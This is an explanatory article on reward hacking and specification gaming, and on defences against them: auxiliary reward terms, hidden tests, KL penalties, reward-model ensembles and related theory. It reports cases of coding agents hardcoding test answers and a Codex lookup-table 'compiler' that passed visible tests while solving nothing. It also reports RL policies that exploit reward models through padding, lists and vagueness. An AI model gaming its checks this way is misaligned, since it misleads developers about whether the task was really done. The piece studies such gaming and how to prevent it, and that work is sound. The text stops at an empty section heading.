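# Using several loss terms to prevent the gaming of a single metric

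## How a single metric is gamed, and four measures against it

Specification gaming occurs when an optimised system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. It can arise wherever a system learns by trial and error to maximise a score. One defence is to train on several scores, chosen so that no single trick raises them all.

A training algorithm needs a number to raise or lower as it adjusts a model. Engineers call this number a loss if training lowers it and a reward if training raises it, so a reward is a loss with its sign reversed. Training cannot observe the designers' true objective in full, so they use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that a proxy maps many different behaviours to the same score, so a valid proof and an invented one can earn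 equal marks. Gaming means raising the proxy while the true objective stagnates or falls. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking, but the survey reserves that name for cases where the true objective gets worse.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, which came later, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

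### A coding assistant and its tests

One example is a coding assistant, a language model that writes programs from descriptions. It produces more code than anyone can read, so its developers reward it when its programs pass automated tests. Each test runs a program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. The assistant can see these tests and rerun them without limit. The true objective is a program that does everything in the description, and the share of visible tests passed is a proxy for it.

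The assistant can special-case the tests by writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with test cases and the script that ran them. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers in 0.7% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI in none. On the other nine, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, Codex hardcoded answers in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. Nine problems is a tiny sample and the agents date from 2025, but the higher rate on these problems makes sense, because special-casing may be the only way to get the reward when an honest solution earns nothing.

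*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build whole systems, including a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that only looked up each input in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of a hidden set that the agent never saw. The search procedure around Codex kept whichever candidate scored best on the visible tests. It had already found a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but dropped it in favour of the table. The procedure only selected among finished programs and involved no training, but selection by a proxy exerts the same kind of pressure as training on one.

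An agent can game a metric without planning to cheat. On a database task in the same benchmark, agents often wrote a separate handler for each query command. One such program passed every visible test, because each test used only one command, but it passed only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined commands. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of failure far more common than deliberate exploits.

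### Four measures

Developers can add further terms, or separately computed parts, to the reward. In addition to test results, they might reward a favourable verdict from a second language model that reads the code, and a program no longer than the task needs. The tests then supply the primary reward, which defines the task, and the other terms are auxiliary rewards for the developers' other goals. Developers hope that a trick that satisfies one term will fail another. For example, the lookup table passes the tests, but any competent reader notices that it contains no compiler. Whether this works depends on how independent the terms are. Two test suites that one engineer writes from the same notes will probably miss the same cases. Adding terms also doesn't help with a goal that none of them measures.

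The developers can also cross-check the measure by comparing it with others or with held-out data. In the example, they keep some tests hidden and run them on the finished program. A program that looks up stored answers fails these tests because its table has no entries for inputs the assistant never saw. If the visible pass rate rises but the hidden one doesn't, the developers know to stop, repair the visible tests or go back to an earlier version. Cross-checking helps them detect gaming but doesn't reduce the incentive for it.

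Another danger is regression, the loss of an ability that an earlier version had. For example, the assistant may learn to make new tests pass by rewriting shared functions, which breaks old features. A regression penalty lowers the reward for each test that passed before and now fails. This should stop training from producing visible gains that come with losses where nobody is looking any more. A broader form penalizes any movement away from the old version, even if no test has broken.

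Finally, developers can adjust the weight of each term during training. An assistant may learn to write short, tidy programs long before it learns to write correct ones, and with fixed weights, training can increase the reward for brevity and tidiness while neglecting correctness. To keep any one term from dominating, an adaptive weight follows a rule, such as decreasing once the term reaches its target and increasing while it lags. Some designs instead use a gate, which gives an auxiliary reward only to the extent that the answer has earned the primary one.

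### Adding the terms up

Several terms still have to become one number, because training follows one number. The usual method is a weighted sum:

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wK rK

Here r1 to rK are the K terms and w1 to wK are their weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's paper on training a model to reason, used a very simple version with two terms. One rewarded a correct final answer in mathematics, or code that passed a fixed set of test cases. The other rewarded correct format, which meant placing the reasoning between prescribed markers. DeepSeek-AI added the two with equal weight. If each term is 1 or 0 and both weights are 1, four kinds of answer are possible.

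| Answer | Correctness | Format | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, well formatted | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| right, badly formatted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| wrong, well formatted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows score the same, though nobody who uses the model would call them equally good. Once the terms are added, training can't distinguish the rows. Both terms are sound, and the tie comes entirely from adding them.

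Doubling the weight on correctness breaks this tie, 2 to 1, but the fix stops working as auxiliary terms are added. With three auxiliary terms at weight 1 each, a wrong answer that satisfies all three scores 3 and beats a right answer that satisfies none. Enough auxiliary terms can outweigh correctness at any finite weight. Auxiliary terms can also reduce performance. DeepSeek-AI later added a third term, the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the target language, because the model mixed English and Chinese. The company's own comparison showed slightly worse results with the term, but it kept the term for readability.

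### From rewards to advantages

An algorithm can't determine from a reward alone whether to make an answer more or less likely, because whether a score of 1 is good depends on what the other attempts earned. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method in *DeepSeek-R1*, makes this comparison explicit. It treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of answers (16 in DeepSeek-AI's runs), and GRPO scores each one against the rest.

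Suppose the coding assistant writes four programs for one task, and only the first passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0.

1. The mean is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for the first program and −0.25 for each of the others.
2. The standard deviation measures the spread of the rewards. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out: square the differences, average them over the group, take the root. The squares are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625, their average is 0.1875, and the root is about 0.433.
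3. Dividing the differences by 0.433 gives about 1.73 for the first program and −0.58 for each of the other three.

These last figures are the advantages. Training raises the probability of an answer if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. If all four programs pass, or all four fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, because the differences and the standard deviation both grow tenfold.

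The division by the standard deviation is disputed. In a group of 16 with one right answer, that answer gets an advantage of about 3.87; with eight right answers, each gets 1. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a bias towards prompts on which nearly all answers agree, and reports a proposal to drop the division. Without it, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5. In Lambert's view, dropping it would also weaken the signal from hard prompts, where the model can learn the most from a rare success.

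In a group made up of the four answers from the table, the sums are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1, and the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The right but badly formatted answer has an advantage of 0, the same as the wrong but well-formatted one, so training neither encourages nor discourages either of them.

### Reward models and KL divergence

Some qualities, such as whether an explanation is helpful, can't be checked by running a test. To score them, developers train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and its loss is −log σ(chosen score − rejected score), where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability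 is about 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. Reducing the loss therefore widens the lead of the answers people preferred. For its helpfulness scores, DeepSeek-AI used another language model instead of people to judge the answers. It also kept chosen and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to favour length. A learned score is still an approximation, and a policy trained on it can find its errors. In the final training stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used preference scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had seen that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

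KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. For a new policy P and a reference Q, it is the sum, over all possible answers x, of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the policies are identical. If a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference gives each 50%, and the new policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural logarithms. If the reference had given the favoured answer only 1%, the divergence would be about 3.8. The measure is therefore most sensitive to answers that the reference almost never gave, which probably include many exploits. Developers multiply the divergence by a coefficient and subtract the result from the reward. This penalises useful changes as well as harmful ones, so a large coefficient slows both. DeepSeek-AI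 set its coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which lets the policy move far from where it started.

### Training terms and held-out measures

Every term in the loss or reward, whether a test suite, a reward model or a KL penalty, shapes the updates. If an answer raises a term through a flaw in that term, its advantage goes up and training makes similar answers more likely, even if no one intends this. A held-out measure stays out of the loss and reward and is used only to check the result. Training cannot exploit it directly, because scoring well on it does not make an answer more probable. If developers move the hidden tests into the reward, those tests become another training term, and the developers need new hidden tests. Developers can also make a held-out measure less reliable without ever training on it. If they produce fifty versions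 and release the one with the best hidden score, they have selected for whatever raises that score, including flaws in the measure.

The choice of held-out measure matters as much as keeping it out of training. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a model does well on training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, from over-optimisation, where the model does improve on the proxy but the proxy is wrong. Testing on new inputs exposes overfitting but does little to reveal over-optimisation if the same faulty reward model does the scoring, since its errors apply to new answers as well.

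For code, Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and treat the gap as the amount of gaming. The lookup table's gap of 97 percentage points is clear evidence of gaming, but smaller gaps are harder to interpret. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which splits its tests in a similar way, does not treat passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones as proof of reward hacking, because an honest program can contain a mistake. Gabor and colleagues found honest solutions that failed a single hidden test. They also found three solutions by Claude Code that passed every visible and hidden test with a shortcut that does not solve the problem in general. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, because their hidden suite is finite, a program with no gap may still be wrong on inputs that neither suite contains.

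## A model of an incomplete objective

A coding assistant's reward can include terms for passing tests, brevity and readability but none for security. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the effect of such an omission mathematically. Under its assumptions, leaving out a single thing the designers care about can make unlimited optimisation worse than doing nothing.

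In the model, a robot acts for a human who wants to improve the world. The state of the world is a list of L numerical attributes, and the human's utility (the true objective) rises with each one. Resources are scarce, so the attributes cannot all keep rising together. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human can include only some of the attributes in the proxy. The robot then raises the proxy as far as resources allow, and the human knows nothing else about how it will behave.

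The paper's example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of their values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also ends in a loss. If the proxy is the plain sum of its two attributes, they finish at about 7.07 each and the other two at 0, for a total utility of 14.1. Setting all four attributes to 5 would have given a total of 20.

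### Dividing a budget of 9

A smaller example shows how much depends on the shape of the true objective. Suppose a robot divides a budget of 9 among three goods, a, b and c. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts in one version, and the sum of their natural logarithms in the other. The proxy is the same sum over only the goods the designers listed.

| Goods in the proxy | Final division (a, b, c) | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
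|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9, 0, 0 | 3 | minus infinity |
| a and b | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | minus infinity |
| a, b and c | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 | 3.30 |

When each good's value is the square root of its amount, optimizing a proxy with k goods allocates 9/k to each, so the total value is 3√k. Every added term therefore raises the total, but by less than the one before.

With logarithms, adding the second term does not improve the outcome. Cutting a good from 1 to 0.1 subtracts 2.3 points, and each further tenfold cut subtracts another 2.3, without limit. If there were ten goods, a proxy that included nine of them would lead to as bad an outcome as a proxy that included one. Designers who add a term and see no improvement might conclude that the term is useless, when the problem is that another term is still missing.

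If the true value were the plain sum a + b + c, every division would be worth 9, so an omission would do no harm. Real objectives probably mix these cases. Slightly less readable code is a small loss, but no amount of speed makes up for leaking passwords.

### The theorem and its proof

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, which would raise its score. This need not be a disaster, since in the square-root version an omitted good at its floor contributes 0 and the total is still 3 or 4.24.

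Their main theorem gives a condition under which utility can fall without limit. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below u, however low u is, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof has five steps.

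1. Among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that it exists.
2. Starting from that state, lower an omitted attribute a little. This frees resources and leaves the proxy score unchanged.
3. Spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score.
4. No state worth u or more scores that high, so the new state is worth less than u.
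5. The robot keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum. It therefore passes the score from step 1 at some point, and beyond that score every state is worth less than u.

The floor matters in step 2 because the attribute must have room to fall. In the logarithm version, a floor of 0.01 would stop each omitted term at −4.6, and a lower floor would allow a lower total. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot searches, so a better optimiser doesn't help. Choosing different attributes doesn't help either, as long as one is still missing.

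The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot can raise some incomplete proxy as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. With the plain sum, for example, moving budget from b to a never lowers the total.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe when the condition is likely to hold in terms of an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a little more of the attribute divided by the resources this uses. For the square root of a, the sensitivity is 1/(2√a), which is 0.5 at a = 1 and 0.17 at a = 9. The condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and cost are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute and that the cost of one more unit stays above some minimum. In that case, trades that are worthwhile at first turn bad as the robot continues them.

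### Limiting impact and revising the proxy

One remedy in the paper is to stop the robot from changing anything outside the proxy. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. Suppose the budget example starts with one unit of each good and six units unspent. A robot that raises a while holding b and c at 1 ends with 7 units of a. Utility rises from 3 to 4.65 in the square-root version and from 0 to 1.95 in the logarithm version. Without the restriction, the same proxy leads to a utility of 3 in the square-root version and minus infinity in the logarithm version.

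The robot has to leave alone many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be hard to do reliably. A later section covers a rough substitute, which is to penalize movement away from an earlier model.

The other remedy is for the human to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if the robot is unrestricted, because it might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, one that lowers an omitted attribute only to raise something in the proxy. At each revision, the human fills the proxy with the most sensitive attributes, those that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. Small shifts of resources from omitted attributes to these then raise utility. This gain is guaranteed only near the current state, so the robot must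 not change the world faster than the human can respond. The guarantee also ends when the most sensitive omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as those in the proxy, which can happen well short of the best outcome.

Combining the two remedies reaches the best outcome if utility and the resource constraint have the right curvature. In each round, the human puts the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds everything else fixed. In the square-root version, a division of 1, 2, 6 has a value of 4.86. The robot first evens out a and c, which gives 3.5, 2, 3.5 and a value of 5.16. It then evens out a and b, which gives 2.75, 2.75, 3.5 and a value of 5.19. Further rounds approach 3, 3, 3 and a value of 5.20. The proxy never has more than two terms in a round, whereas a fixed proxy with two terms ends at 4.24.

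This is an argument for changing the weights during training, but it requires the human to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those outside the proxy. Designers without even a held-out measure of security can't tell when to add security to the reward.

### Paying people for several tasks

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

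Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right. In their model, a worker divides attention between tasks, receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance, and is happy to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. One of their examples is a building contractor. The homeowner can measure his punctuality but not his care and courtesy, and the job is worth nothing without care. With a fixed wage, the contractor does the amount of work he is happy to do and divides it as the homeowner wishes, because he has no preference himself. With any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality pays more than an hour spent on care, so he spends no time on care. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, so the result doesn't depend on bonuses making income uncertain.

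Holmstrom and Milgrom see the same pattern in fast food. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Their explanation is that a manager with a strong sales incentive would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to someone else.

When an objective leaves out important terms, training should optimise it less hard. Shrinking the reward won't do this in GRPO, because the method rescales rewards within each group. The nearest equivalents of a weak bonus are fewer training steps or a stronger penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

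### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Both models assume that attributes compete for resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dropped this assumption and asked when a proxy is safe to optimise, whatever path training takes. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy π′ scores higher than another policy π on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

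"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but a lower true reward (1 versus 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. Any gain on this proxy is worth at least 1 to the owner, and leaving the kitchen uncleaned loses at most 1.

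That result depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. For example, one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans any other room, so it scores 0.6 on both measures. Another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

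Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and all stationary stochastic policies, which choose actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They show that a proxy is unhackable over these policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores them all equally. The same holds when the set is restricted to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. They find that every true reward has some useful unhackable proxy only for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic ones, provided the policies don't all behave identically. The negative result is more relevant to language models because they assign probabilities to answers.

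The hackability result is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The theorem shows that optimisation ends badly, whereas hackability means only that a bad step exists somewhere, and training might never take it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward as evidence of hackability even when training is very unlikely to find them. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The result does rule out a general proof that an imperfect proxy is safe under unlimited training. They advise restricting the possible policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating the trained policy before deployment.

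Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Whether a proxy counts as hackable therefore depends on the choice of reference policy. In the square-root version of the budget example, optimising a and b earns a true reward of 4.24, which is more than a reference that holds one unit of each good earns (3) but less than one that divides the budget evenly (5.20).

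### When attributes support each other

The theorem requires every attribute to use up resources, so that lowering one always frees some for another. This condition fails when attributes support each other. Suppose each unit of resources used on a also produces half a unit of b and half a unit of c without using more resources. Optimising a alone then gives a = 9, b = 4.5 and c = 4.5. The sum of square roots is 7.24 and the sum of logarithms is 5.21, so neither collapses. Cutting b would free no resources for the robot to use on a. Every omitted attribute needs this support, though. If using resources on a produces b but not c, the sum of logarithms still goes to minus infinity.

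Holmstrom and Milgrom obtain a similar result for wages. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus on the measured task is B1 − B2 × C12/C22. B1 and B2 are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C12 is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C22 is how quickly the marginal cost of the unmeasured task grows with effort on it. If B1, B2 and C22 are all 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when the tasks compete (C12 = 0.5) and 1.5 when they support each other (C12 = −0.5). Strong incentives on a measured task are therefore a good idea when work on it makes the unmeasured task easier.

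The link between a rewarded trait and quality has to be causal, because a correlation in past data can disappear under training. Wang and colleagues describe how traits such as length and a deferential tone come to stand in for quality in a reward model's score. Producing more of these traits is easier than reasoning better, so training amplifies them. If longer answers were better in past data only because careful people wrote them, rewarding length produces padding.

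### Stopping early

The theorem is about optimisation that continues without limit. In the budget example with one unit of each good and six unspent, a robot that optimises a, spending the free budget first, raises the sum of square roots from 3 to 4.65. The value falls only once the robot starts taking from b and c, and eventually returns to 3. Someone who stopped the robot when the free budget ran out would keep the whole gain, even though the proxy omits b and c.

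Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such a rise and fall occurs. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and built proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, a substantial share, but most of these imperfect proxies were safe to optimise to the end. They also derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. Any rule with this guarantee will sometimes stop a run that would have kept improving.

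In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine whether designers could easily avoid the disastrous cases, which they think the earlier model left open. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and derive a lower bound on how much information about the true objective such a reward must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is the reciprocal of the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, because the designers have to specify alternatives in case the first safe outcome turns out to be impossible. For a coding agent, they suggest that the bound could be millions or billions of terabytes.

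That estimate depends on figures that nobody has measured. The formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte, if the safety threshold is 0.5, the value of optimising an arbitrary reward is 0.01 (including the formula's allowance for variance) and the chance of bringing about any given outcome is one in a million. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

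Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They show that, under a mild condition, optimising some proxy to a limited extent beats the best policy available without any information, however little information the designers can supply. They mention early stopping and staying close to an earlier policy as practical ways to limit optimisation. Designers can't tell from the theorem which proxy to use or when to stop, and they need a held-out measure to find the point where true performance peaks.

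## Checking one reward model against others

Finding the point where true performance peaks takes many measurements, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They could then optimise a language model against one of these smaller models, as a proxy for the gold model, and check the gold model's score as often as they liked.

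They optimised against the proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This involves no training, but a larger n selects more strongly for a high proxy score. The KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that changes the policy in small steps. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

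With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 lowers the score to 1.16. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then found that it successfully predicted results at up to 60,000.

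Larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original policy. It only made the policy stop moving away from the original sooner, much like early stopping, though this result may depend on the training settings.

More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplied one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks a loss. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 multiplies the labelling cost by ten but raises log M only from 9.2 to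 11.5, and the attainable gain by only about 12%.

### Five copies of one reward model

A cheaper method is to train several proxies, called an ensemble, on the same data and compare their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used five reward models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 44 million. In half of the experiments, they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons because human annotators disagree with each other at about that rate.

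If K models give an answer the scores R1 to RK, there are three ways to combine them:

mean = (R1 + R2 + ... + RK) / K

worst case = the lowest of R1, R2, ..., RK

variance-penalised score = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared difference from the mean, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for disagreement. The table applies the three formulas to invented scores from four models, with λ at 0.5.

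| Answer | Four scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| bad, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.88 |
| excellent, underrated by one model | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| bad, overrated by all four | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

For the first bad answer, the differences from the mean are −1.5 three times and 4.5 once. Their squares average 6.75, and subtracting half of that from the mean of 2.5 gives −0.875. The mean alone ranks this answer above the sound one, because a single large error outweighs three correct scores. The worst case and the variance penalty both rank it below the sound one, but they also rank the excellent answer below the sound one, because one model is wrongly harsh. None of the three formulas helps with the answer in the last row.

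In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three formulas beat the average single model, with gold scores up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, while the worst case and the variance penalty did not.

Reinforcement learning was harder to protect. The two cautious formulas reduced the fall in the gold score, but they prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably hurt performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the fall, and it ended with a clearly lower gold score.

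Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance-penalised score. This supports the idea behind the method, since a policy that trains on the mean drifts towards answers that some models overrate. Adding a fourth model noticeably improved results, but a fifth added little.

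### Errors that all the copies share

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model are too similar to correct each other. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text, and it is so expensive that the reward models in most ensembles share a single pretrained model. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained each one five times on the reward data, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. The preferences came directly from people, not from a gold model.

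The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore of little use for predicting how a reward model will behave under optimisation.

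Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five. With best-of-n sampling on the Reddit summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original policy in these shares of cases:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| average single model | 85.3% |
| mean of five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| mean of five models, different pretraining | 90% |

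Using reward models with different pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. The formula for combining their scores mattered less here than it did for Coste and colleagues. Taking the mean was usually the best option or close to it, while taking the lowest score did poorly. One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier experiments deliberately added label noise, which makes large errors by individual models more common.

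Taking the lowest score can also fail because the usual reward-model loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score on a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. If one of five sound models scored every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others did, its score would always be the lowest there, and the other four would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with an extra loss term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

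In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining were the least likely to end in a falling score, but they didn't stop the policy from finding exploits:

- With a reward for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human preference data it was about 8%, for chosen and rejected answers alike.
- With a reward for good summaries, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post.
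- With a reward for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary with few details has little in it that could be false.

The ensemble failed in these cases because its members agreed. Each had learned to slightly prefer or tolerate some trait, and applied this to answers far outside its training data, so the scores had a high mean and a low variance, as in the last row of the table of invented scores. Eisenstein and colleagues also detected more gaming when they used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, as the evaluator instead of a reward model. A held-out judge trained on the same data as the reward models can also share their errors.

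Later work supports the pessimistic reading. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles of four reward models, using either the lowest score or a variance penalty, and the gold score still declined during reinforcement learning. They were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best out of the ensembles, but they also measured the likely cause of the decline. They separated answers made up entirely of word choices that fit the reward model's training data from answers containing at least one that didn't. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons in the first group and 58.1% in the second, where guessing would give 50%. The second group grew as training went on. Their own method assigns the lowest possible value to these unfamiliar choices, and the gold score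 kept rising with it at all three proxy sizes they tried.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every answer. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed a variant that needs less computation to run, called weight-averaged reward models. Developers train several reward models under different conditions, average each parameter across the models, and run only the resulting model. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on another merged reward model, says this approach makes scores on unfamiliar answers more reliable.

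Averaging the parameters would give exactly the mean of the members' scores if each score were a plain weighted sum of the model's inputs, but neural networks are more complicated, so the two can differ. The merged model also produces only one score, so training can't penalise disagreement between members or use the lowest of their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the method had been tried only on models with the same pretraining, a kind of ensemble that helped less in their own tests.

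Other designs save money by sharing most of the network. One gives a single network several small scoring layers. Another, called a LoRA ensemble, gives each member its own small set of extra parameters throughout the network. *UMM-RM* reports that a comparison of the two found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking. That fits the results on pretraining, since members that share less of the network can differ more in their mistakes.

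### Why independence matters

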